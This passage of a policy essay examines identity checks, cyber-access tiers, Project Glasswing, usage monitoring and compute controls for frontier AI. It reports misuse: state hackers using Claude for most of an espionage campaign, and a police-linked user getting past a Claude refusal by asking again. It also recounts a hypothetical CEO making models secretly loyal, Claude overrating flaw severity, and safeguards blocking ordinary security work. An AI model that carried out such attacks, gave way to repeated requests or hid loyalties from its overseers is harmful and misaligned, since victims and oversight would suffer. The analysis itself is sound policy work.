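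Egan and Heim would require a customer near the threshold to provide proof of incorporation, a list of directors and a short account of what the computing power was for. The customer would also have to give the name, birth date, nationality, home address and government ID number of everyone who controlled the company or owned at least a quarter of it. The cloud company would keep these records and share some of them with competitors to catch evasion. It would report customers who fit a "high-risk" profile to the US government, which could order it to stop serving them. Strong ties to a country of concern or unclear funding could make a customer fit that profile. Cloud companies would also keep records of refusals, but Egan and Heim's list of requirements includes no appeal for a customer who is refused.

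An evader could split one large project among several accounts or hide behind a shell company. Splitting is difficult because training works best on a single cluster of closely connected chips, and a customer usually has to negotiate an order that large with a sales team. Cloud companies could catch more evaders by comparing customer lists, though antitrust law may restrict this. Egan and Heim point to a cryptographic method that would let two companies see only the names their lists share.

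Because the threshold is so high, the scheme exempts nearly all customers but also misses nearly all misuse. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some small, specialized models already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and their scheme doesn't cover the compute used to run a finished model. The simulated network attack that AISI priced at $46 cost about a millionth as much as training GPT-4. Compute KYC could help detect a hostile military or an unknown company building a frontier model, but it would do little against criminals.

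It would also give the government new power over AI developers. Egan and Heim prefer controls on rented compute to controls on chip sales partly because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while nobody can take back an exported chip. They add that the same checks could later be used to enforce other rules, such as safety commitments that are now voluntary. But whoever defines "high-risk" could stretch the definition to cover a political opponent's company, and a developer that loses its compute mid-training may not survive a long dispute.

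In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a much broader rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign account holder (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024). The rule relies on the president's emergency economic powers. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) traces the requirement to an order President Trump signed on January 19, 2021. President Biden's order of October 2023 extended it to foreign resellers and required reports on foreigners who train large AI models. According to Blank Rome, another law firm, the reports would cover models that could help with malicious hacking, and Commerce could bar particular foreigners, or customers in whole countries, from American cloud services.

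Egan and Heim would check any customer, American or foreign, who needs an enormous amount of compute. The Commerce Department's proposal would check foreign customers of any size, including a shopkeeper in Brazil who rents a small server. It would not check Americans, so it would miss a terrorist in Ohio. Slack, Duffy and colleagues warned technology companies in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the proposal also covered services that speed up websites or look up their addresses. Egan and Heim had suggested a compromise, with light checks for everyone and thorough ones only near the frontier.

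Commerce had not finalized the rule by March 2025, the date of the copy used for *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. By then, Trump had rescinded Biden's order, the basis for requiring reports on AI training, but Trump's own 2021 order on customer identification did not depend on Biden's. It is unclear whether Commerce still intends to finish the rule.

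Banks have been subject to know-your-customer (KYC) rules for decades, and the best figures on these rules are for their cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion worldwide on preventing financial crime in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the US. For more than a decade, US regulators barely enforced the requirement that banks report large transactions, and banks largely ignored it. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 caused a sharp rise in reports, but it also led customers to evade the rule, typically by splitting transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

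This history suggests that AI companies will not check customers carefully unless someone penalizes them for failing to, and that people will learn to stay under any published threshold. It doesn't show that the checks are justified, which depends on how many crimes they prevent and how many honest customers they shut out. Egan and Heim give neither figure.

### Proving who you are to use a model

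Identity checks on users of a finished model apply to attackers whom compute KYC would miss. OpenAI began verifying organizations in 2025. A developer shows a photo ID from a permitted country and proves a connection to the organization (Forrester, *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*). An analyst told IT Brew (2025) that this verified the organization but not the individuals using the model.

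In February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a program for security professionals. Attacking and defending computer systems take much the same skills, so safeguards that block attackers also block people who test their own systems. OpenAI lifts some of these restrictions for users it has vetted. One version of its GPT-5.5 model refuses fewer of their requests for help with finding bugs and studying malware. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals have to pass government ID and know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Organizations tell OpenAI who they are, who their main contact is and how they plan to use the model.

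Identity checks widen access when the model would otherwise refuse everyone, because they let verified defenders use it, but they restrict access when anyone could otherwise use the model in full. Much of the disagreement over these checks comes from people comparing them with different alternatives.

Anthropic introduced identity checks in April 2026 for "certain capabilities" and what it calls routine integrity checks. It asks users for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. Another company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can look at them through Persona's system when needed, such as during an appeal. It promises not to train models on them or share them for marketing, but it will hand them over in response to a valid legal demand.

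TechRadar reported that some users feared the companies would store their data and use it for other purposes. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* did let Persona use the data to improve its fraud prevention, and the current version still permits use for fraud prevention in general. The larger privacy risk is that verification links a legal name to an account. People ask AI models about their health, marriages and politics, and a government that obtains the records of an account linked to a passport can identify the person who asked.

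The checks also exclude some people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic rejects photocopies, digital driver's licenses, student cards and temporary paper IDs, so a refugee whose only ID is a temporary paper one would fail. Users who fail can try again or write to the company. Banned users can appeal, but the appeal goes to Anthropic's own safeguards team.

Anthropic uses more demanding checks for security work. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered three tiers of access since October, each relaxing the safeguards on the company's strongest models a little further.

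| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Authorized break-in tests, building attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Users allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
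| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The standards are public and fairly specific, which leaves less room for favoritism. A security firm can qualify for Red Team Access if, for instance, it has been credited with finding a recently published software flaw. A small firm without such a credential must be at least a year old and employ two certified testers. These requirements favor established firms over talented newcomers, and they measure professional standing rather than good intentions.

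Anthropic can still withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. To get the highest tier, a foreign electricity company has to accept a review involving the US government, even if its own government is on poor terms with Washington.

### Stolen accounts and honest mistakes

Vetting a user achieves little if a criminal can steal the user's account. Since September 1, 2026, OpenAI has required individual members of its program to log in with a hardware security key, a small device they plug into a laptop or tap against a phone. Members without a key return to ordinary access. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes such keys, notes that criminals can't steal one with a phishing email. Anthropic requires organizations in its program to replace the digital keys their software uses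 at least every seven days, and from December 15 even Defense Access will require phishing-resistant logins.

These rules show that both companies take account theft seriously, but there is little public evidence of how often thieves or impostors get in. A security key can't stop an employee who passes every check and then works for a criminal group. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access*, the program's current application page, that it doesn't expect the measures to prevent all misuse.

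When few applicants are criminals, even a low error rate can turn away many more honest people than criminals. Suppose 100,000 people apply for access, 100 of them are criminals, and the check refuses 90% of the criminals and 2% of everyone else. It then turns away 90 criminals and 1,998 honest people, or about 22 honest people for every criminal, and still lets in ten criminals.

That may still be worthwhile. If the 1,998 lose only the ability to have an AI write working attacks, most of them will manage without it, and the benefit of stopping 90 attackers could far outweigh their loss. But losing the whole model would deprive them of a tool for work and study because of other people's crimes. The case for identity checks is therefore much stronger when they restrict only a narrow set of dangerous abilities. Both companies' security programs follow this pattern, since people who don't qualify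 can still use the ordinary models.

The benefit also ends once an open-weight model has the same ability, because the 90 criminals in the example can then download that model. Companies may keep the check and the records long after that.

### Project Glasswing

A company can also choose the users itself instead of screening applicants. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public in April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

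Anthropic named eleven outside partners at the launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. After the free use ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

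In June Anthropic expanded the program to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and health systems. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on a new partner's software could be catastrophic, and for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

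A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, the safeguarded version, to the public and gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5. The White House soon interrupted access to both by barring foreign nationals. In August Anthropic let its large business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). The three tiers followed in October, and Glasswing members moved into the highest one. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the public models' cautious safeguards block most security work, so defenders need another way to get access.

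### Did the head start work?

The argument for giving defenders a head start is that attackers and software owners can use the same model to find a flaw, and owners need time to fix it. Anthropic expected other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months of June and thought some might release them without safeguards. Three security organizations concluded in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that attackers using AI would probably overwhelm defenders in the near term.

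Partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, according to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version. By October the total had passed 100,000, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). That figure counts discovered flaws, which remain dangerous until someone fixes them.

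For open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself, Anthropic (2026) publishes how far the flaws have got. These are the counts for November 2:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 629 |

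Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, and Anthropic had reported only a small share of what its models found. Anthropic attributes the delay to the human work of checking each flaw. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked the company to slow down. Some reports may also be wrong, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without an outside check.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, examined Anthropic's public ledger around the start of September. He found 202 fixes, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Claude also overrated the flaws' severity. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

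Security expert Bruce Schneier had earlier complained about the missing details. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project a fantastic PR move, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers. For the flaws it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a *hash*, a string of characters computed from the description, so that outsiders can later confirm that nobody has altered it. But a hash can't show that a flaw is real or serious, and most of the findings don't have one, so people still have to trust Anthropic's claims about them.

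The head start lasted about five months. By early September, anyone could get the open-weight model GLM-5.3, which Lambert judged to be at a similar level. Anthropic's dashboard then listed 26,153 possible flaws in open-source software and, by Anthropic's own count, 421 fixes. Over the next two months, those totals rose by almost 12,000 possible flaws and 208 fixes. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the project had not yet reduced the risk enough.

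Companies that could repair their own code did much better, because their staff could change it without waiting for a volunteer. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. So the head start probably helped, but it helped the best-equipped defenders most. For open-source software, funding maintainers might have improved safety more than a longer period of exclusive access.

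### Who should choose the defenders?

Anthropic decided which organizations could protect themselves first. Its choices were defensible, because a fix to Linux or a major browser protects billions of people outside Glasswing, and a public process to pick the partners could have used up the whole head start. But all eleven outside partners at the launch were American. The later measure of how many people an attack could affect also favors large systems over, for example, all of Norway's hospitals, because a successful attack on them would affect fewer than six million people.

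Access was also commercially valuable. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that security companies were scrambling to get frontier models into their products. A security company without access may lose customers to one that has it. Three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Anthropic's models. Their inclusion isn't evidence of favoritism, because they would belong on almost any list of companies whose software needs protecting. But outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic chose its partners for safety or for business reasons when both would have produced the same list.

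In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend giving powerful hacking abilities first to the people who secure critical systems, with several parties monitoring how they use them. Glasswing closely followed the first half of this advice. Its partners were defenders who had to meet security requirements. Within six months, access widened from about 50 organizations to 200 and then to individual researchers, making it much broader than in the case that most worried Davidson and colleagues, where a single holder has these abilities.

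Monitoring is largely missing from the program. Anthropic consulted the US government when it expanded the program, and the government now helps review applications for the highest tier. This puts a check on the company, but it also gives influence to a party with its own interests, since intelligence agencies use undisclosed flaws to spy on other countries. If the company and the government agreed to refuse a defender for a bad reason, no one else would be in a position to object.

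Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and the public sector, might eventually be best placed to do this work. When it set up the three tiers six months later, applications still went to Anthropic. An outside panel that could review and overturn refusals would be a modest start. It would sometimes admit the wrong applicants, but they would face the same safeguards as other users in their tier, and defenders with a good case could appeal to someone other than the company that refused them.

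## Does monitoring AI use prevent misuse or enable surveillance?

Unlike an identity check, which happens before a customer uses the model, monitoring tracks what the customer does with it, so it can catch a vetted employee who turns to crime or a thief using somebody else's account. It also lets a company serve people it knows little about, because the company can cut them off later if they misuse the model. But the company has to examine private conversations, and anyone who can search them for signs of an attack can also use them to identify dissent.

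### How companies monitor use

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitors ChatGPT. Software scans what people write and upload. It uses *classifiers*, programs that sort text into categories such as harmless or possibly violent, and compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal images. When the software flags an account, a trained reviewer reads the conversation and looks at the user's earlier behavior. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case to investigators. Banned users can appeal.

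OpenAI notifies the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, a weapon or a date.

A classifier can also block an answer immediately, as Anthropic's does for dangerous biology. Blocking requires no stored records, but it works on one request at a time. Reviewers need older conversations because, as OpenAI points out, a message can seem harmless until someone sees that it is part of a pattern.

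### What monitoring has caught

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its coding tool, Claude Code. The users were attacking about thirty technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic judged with high confidence that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each hacking campaign. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning victims. Monitoring cut the campaign short, but only after the group had broken into a few of its targets.

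OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, including scammers, hackers and authoritarian governments. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) concluded that they mostly used AI to speed up old methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) found that in most of the hacking operations it described, AI carried out or coordinated the attack itself. In one case, a Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. In another, criminals used a stolen AI account key for about three weeks to attack more companies.

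These cases show that monitoring finds serious attackers, including state agencies. The share of attackers it finds is unknown, because nobody can count the ones it misses and the companies choose which cases to publish.

The evidence on biology is harder to interpret, because monitoring can reveal troubling research without settling whether it is misuse. In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and escape the immune system. Such work could help develop vaccines, but it could also produce a more dangerous virus, and the applicants planned to do it at a military research institute. Anthropic banned the accounts involved, but the operator of the service behind them was back within days. Anthropic published four other biological cases and does not claim that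 any of the scientists intended harm.

Most bans never appear in such case studies. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, compared with 690,000 in the same months of 2025 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). The newer total also includes people who broke the terms of service or used Claude from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, so it isn't a count of dangerous users.

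Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in those six months of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. If it had made mistakes at the same rate among users who didn't appeal, it would have wrongly banned 1.2 million accounts. The real number is probably lower, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but Anthropic decides the appeals itself and may not recognize all of its mistakes.

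### A million false alarms

Criminals are rare, which causes even more trouble for monitoring than for identity checks because a detector examines every user. Suppose a service has one billion users, of whom 1,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will correctly flag 990 people and wrongly flag 999,999, so only about one flagged user in a thousand is malicious.

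The company can't ban or report a million people on that basis, so it needs a closer look. Suppose a reviewer reads each flagged conversation, and an investigator then examines the full account of everyone who still looks suspicious. If each of these steps keeps 95% of the malicious users and clears 99% of the innocent ones, the numbers change as follows:

| Stage | Malicious users under suspicion | Innocent users under suspicion |
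|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| After the detector | 990 | 999,999 |
| After the reviewer | 941 | 10,000 |
| After the investigator | 893 | 100 |

By the end of the review, nine out of ten remaining suspects are malicious. But strangers have read the conversations of about a million innocent people and searched the full accounts of 10,000. At ten minutes per conversation, the first reading alone would take about 90 full-time reviewers a year.

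The example also overstates how well reviewers would catch the software's mistakes, because it assumes that their errors are independent of the software's. If the software flags a virologist's questions, the reviewer will probably find them suspicious too. To clear the virologist, the company needs different information, such as an employer, a location or a longer history. False alarms therefore create pressure to collect more data about everyone, because the company can't know in advance whom it will need to clear.

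The number of innocent people flagged also depends on whether the error rate is per user or per conversation. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of each day's conversations instead of 0.1% of users, and the errors are independent, it will flag about 31% of innocent daily users at least once a year.

Monitoring works much better when it starts from a good lead. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation in Cambodia that began with a tip from WhatsApp. If a tip narrows the search to 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious, the detector in the example will correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about ten.

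Surveillance used to require people to review files, and no police force had enough staff to read a million of them. AI weakens that limit. Anthropic found that a Chinese religious affairs intelligence unit that once needed many teams of analysts had shrunk to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. A company could similarly use AI so that fewer people read private conversations, and a government could use it to investigate every false alarm.

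### Who gets the records?

In the US, companies mostly decide for themselves how long to keep conversations. Anthropic's consumer rules in 2025 allowed it to keep a flagged conversation for up to two years and the classifier's score for up to seven. Courts can override a company's choice. In May 2025, a judge in the *New York Times*' copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve even chats that users had deleted, and the order lasted until September. A US agency can also ask a company to preserve a user's data for 90 days, though Anthropic notes that such a request doesn't by itself require the company to disclose the data.

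Police generally need a warrant to read the messages themselves. OpenAI's figures for late 2025 and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* show how often governments have asked for data:

| Type of request | July–December 2025 | Of these, led to disclosure | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account information without messages | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Messages | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergencies | 10 | 1 | 28 |

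The number of requests is tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but requests for messages nearly doubled in six months and the other two types almost tripled.

National security requests are harder to track. The US government can demand information through foreign intelligence orders or through National Security Letters, which don't need a judge's approval. Anthropic discloses the number of these requests a year late and only as a range. For 2024 it reported between 0 and 99, so the public can't tell whether it received any.

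US law also requires companies to report child sexual abuse images that they find. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 such reports and Anthropic made 15,079. Of Anthropic's reports, 12,614 came from software that matches files against known images. This kind of monitoring has relatively few false alarms because the software looks for exact evidence of a past crime instead of predicting what a person will do next.

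A company that monitors for planned violence has to guess which users will act. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged an account belonging to an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. Human reviewers banned the account, but OpenAI saw no "credible and imminent planning" and did not tell the police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people, six of them at a local school. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized for the company's silence, DW reports. After the killings, OpenAI also changed its rules and told the Canadian government that it would now refer the same account to the police, according to The Logic.

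OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to police on its own initiative from July to September 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*. Governments had asked it for messages in only 146 cases during the previous six months.

Some referrals have probably prevented violence. Park Ji-eun (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24 describes a Florida man who repeatedly told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI alerted the FBI, and local police arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes another Floridian, who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. It is unknown how many of the 200 cases involved a real plan, but OpenAI intends to publish its first report on the subject in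 early 2027.

A test of imminent danger works better for a shooting than for a biological attack, which might take months to prepare. Lee Won-ji (2026) of Korea's *Electronic Times* summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* investigation into hundreds of ChatGPT queries about biological weapons and toxins since the summer of 2025. OpenAI suspended the accounts but didn't notify the authorities. Many of the users may have been curious or careless, and reporting all of them would have overwhelmed investigators. But a ban by one company does little to stop someone who is serious about an attack, and perhaps no one outside the company knows about them.

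*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) proposes a legal duty to report clear threats and an independent panel of experts to judge difficult cases, which companies are poorly placed to judge themselves. A broader duty would do harm because a company fined for missed threats but not for false alarms will report almost everything. Emily Laidlaw, a professor of cybersecurity law, told The Canadian Press that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable" (*Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple*, 2026).

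Canada's government introduced a bill in June 2026 that would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and have crisis protocols for violence and self-harm (The Canadian Press, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step' but safety advocates say more work needed*, 2026). The bill was still before a parliamentary committee in early December. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist (2026) objects that the bill leaves many issues to later regulations. Those regulations could determine whose private conversations reach the police, so they matter more for monitoring than the general duty to act responsibly.

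### The argument for watching everyone

In the base-rate example, the three checks miss 107 of the 1,000 malicious users. That may be acceptable for fraud, but not if each of those users could kill a million people.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or gray (mixed ones). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As an example, he imagines that physicists had discovered a very easy way to cause a nuclear explosion, such as running a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Governments couldn't realistically ban glass, metal and batteries, and a few people among billions would want to destroy a city.

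Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless civilization leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which governments can't reliably stop their citizens from committing crimes, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people have many different motives. Persuasion won't prevent attacks with a bomb that almost anyone could build, because it would have to change the mind of nearly every potential killer. If it is too late to prevent the bomb's invention, governments have to stop nearly every attack before it happens, which Bostrom calls preventive policing.

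He illustrates it with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings and alerts an officer when it detects suspicious behavior. The procedure resembles OpenAI's, except that it covers a person's whole life instead of their conversations with a chatbot.

Bostrom doesn't recommend building such a surveillance system now. He treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also warns that intensive surveillance could strengthen a despotic government, and that building the machinery for totalitarianism is risky even if its builders never intend to use it that way. To reduce these risks, he suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before the system can operate, and limiting officials to the information they need.

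Even with these reservations, such a system could itself lead to lasting tyranny. Software that can spot nearly every terrorist before an attack could probably also spot nearly every opposition movement before its first meeting. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a coup leader who replaced soldiers and police with loyal AI could stay in power indefinitely. If a panopticon already existed, that leader would not have to build one, and its safeguards would last only until the leader could remove them.

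Bostrom's argument is strongest for a weapon that anyone can make from ordinary materials and nobody can defend against. Today's AI doesn't meet those conditions. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that a biological attacker still needs materials, specialized equipment and practical skill, so there are ways to stop an attack without reading everyone's conversations. If AI removed most of those obstacles, the argument for pervasive policing would become much stronger, but the police would also have access to much more powerful AI.

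### The fight over encryption

The US government was in a similar dispute in the 1990s over encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only the intended reader can understand it. Officials feared that criminals would use it to hide their messages from the police.

In the 1990s, the US government controlled exports of encryption and proposed backdoors that would let it read private messages. The best known was the Clipper chip of 1993, which would have encrypted phone calls while giving the government a way to obtain the keys. Few customers wanted it. Prosecutors also began a criminal investigation of Phil Zimmermann under an arms export law after he released a free program for encrypting email, but they dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. By 2000, court rulings and executive decisions had removed most of the export limits.

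Encryption then became the foundation of online banking and shopping. The fear was partly justified, since criminals did adopt encryption and police still complain about messages they can't read. But police could often pursue particular suspects in other ways. In 2020, French and Dutch police penetrated EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with drug traffickers, and obtained millions of messages. The restrictions also caused damage long after they ended. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the deliberately weak encryption once meant for export, leaving their visitors open to attack.

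This history is good evidence against giving a government access to everyone's messages. It is weaker evidence against monitoring AI, because AI can teach someone how to commit a crime, whereas encryption can only conceal it. Encryption also mainly protects people, while an AI model that helps design a virus may help attackers more than defenders.

Another dispute from the same decade more closely resembles the problem of monitoring chatbots. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The narrower law protected chemistry teachers, but it required prosecutors to prove what a defendant knew.

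AI companies face the same choice between judging a user's intent, which requires information about the user, and refusing dangerous details to everyone. In October 2026, OpenAI chose the second approach for some details of past mass attacks, which ChatGPT now withholds regardless of a user's age or reason for asking. This frustrates historians, but it doesn't require keeping records on users.

### Watching the people in charge

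Monitoring the public gives more power to the company that holds the records and to any government that can obtain them, but monitoring powerful users can make power less concentrated.

By reading its customers' conversations, a company can protect people whom those customers are watching. Some of Anthropic's cases involved governments. A consultant to Mali's national security authorities used Claude to design a system for intercepting communications on all the country's mobile networks. In China, a user whom Anthropic linked to the police had Claude name ten private citizens for what the security services call "control", which includes coercive questioning and close monitoring of their movements. Claude refused one request in that operation, but the user got the result by asking again. Anthropic banned the accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) likewise describes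 activity aimed at dissidents and critics of China around the world.

An American company can monitor how Chinese police use its AI more easily than how its own government does, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over domestic surveillance suggests (RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*). The company's own leaders are even harder to monitor because the monitoring team reports to them. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a scenario in which a chief executive tells an AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and no other human knows.

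Someone who gives instructions to an AI system can leave a complete written record, whereas conspirators who talk in person may leave no trace. But a log is only useful against a chief executive if the chief executive can't edit it. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends security that is robust even against senior executives, as well as disclosure of how companies use their compute. Disclosure could expose a secret training run without revealing anyone's conversations, and keeping track of chips could help verify what companies disclose. The log should record who used a model without its normal safeguards and who changed its training data or instructions, and an outside body should hold a copy.

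Several independent bodies, such as an auditor, a legislative committee and a court, should review these records, but the rule for access should depend on whom the records concern. Bostrom's proposal that several parties must agree makes sense for records about members of the public. If each of three independent bodies has a 10% chance of wanting to abuse private records, the chance of abuse is 27% when any one of them can open the records and 0.1% when all three must agree.

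The main danger in monitoring executives and officials is that nobody investigates them. As an invented example, if three bodies each independently have a 10% chance of ignoring signs of a coup, and any one of them can start an investigation, the chance that all three ignore the signs is 0.1%. If all three must agree, the chance that at least one blocks the investigation is 27%. Any reviewer should therefore be able to refuse monitoring of the public, but an investigation of its leaders should go ahead even if a reviewer objects. Having three bodies doesn't help if one person appoints or intimidates them all.

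Both rules have drawbacks. Requiring unanimity could delay the search for someone about to release a pathogen, so emergencies need an exception, with a review afterwards. Letting any one body read officials' records makes leaks more likely, including leaks of military plans, and a hostile legislature could use an investigation to harass a president who had done nothing wrong. Reviewers with security clearances and penalties for leaking would reduce these problems but not remove them.

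Logging leaders' use of AI would do little to stop bioterrorists, and a determined leader might switch the logging off. *AI-Enabled Coups* acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. But if outside bodies receive the log continuously, they will notice when it stops.

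## Should computing power and frontier AI development be centralized?

Identity checks and monitoring mostly apply to people who use a finished AI model. Controls on compute can limit who builds a model or runs one on a large scale.

Compute is easier to control than anything else an AI developer needs. Chips are physical objects that can't be copied like a file of model weights, and very few companies can make good ones. Nvidia designs more AI chips than any other company. TSMC manufactures them, mainly in Taiwan, with machines from the Dutch company ASML that print tiny patterns on silicon. The data centers that house the chips are also hard to hide. The largest one operating in September 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Its computers can draw an estimated 946 megawatts, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked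 by power capacity, 2026*.

People often confuse three policies on compute. A government can restrict chip exports, which limits what other countries can build. It can require chips to report their location or accept remote commands, which gives it some control after the sale. It can also merge frontier development into a single national or international project. Export limits leave American companies competing with one another, while a merger would end that competition, so someone can reasonably support one and oppose the other.

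All three policies are better at holding back the next frontier model than at keeping a given capability from criminals. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy about 290,000 H100s, Nvidia chips from 2022, for 100 days. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers get perhaps 40% of that in practice. Nobody can buy and power that many chips without attracting attention. But if better methods cut the compute needed for the same ability by two-thirds every year, matching that model in 100 days would take about 1,200 chips after five years and five chips after ten.

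### Whose power do chip export controls limit?

The US has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and has about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China, according to figures from Bogaart and colleagues. The gap between the two countries' largest sites is even wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in the US. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient.

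Smugglers get around the controls. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that they took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If those chips performed as well as H100s and somebody assembled them in one place, they would be more than enough for the training run above.

Someone who fears that China's government would use superior AI to dominate other countries has good reason to support the controls. China has no independent court or opposition party that could stop its leaders from abusing such an advantage, and the advantage is harder to gain with about a seventh as much compute as the US. Even if China doubled its compute while the US added none, the US would still have 3.6 times as much. The controls do less to protect people inside China, since the religious affairs unit that used an AI assistant to investigate people did not need a frontier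 data center to do it.

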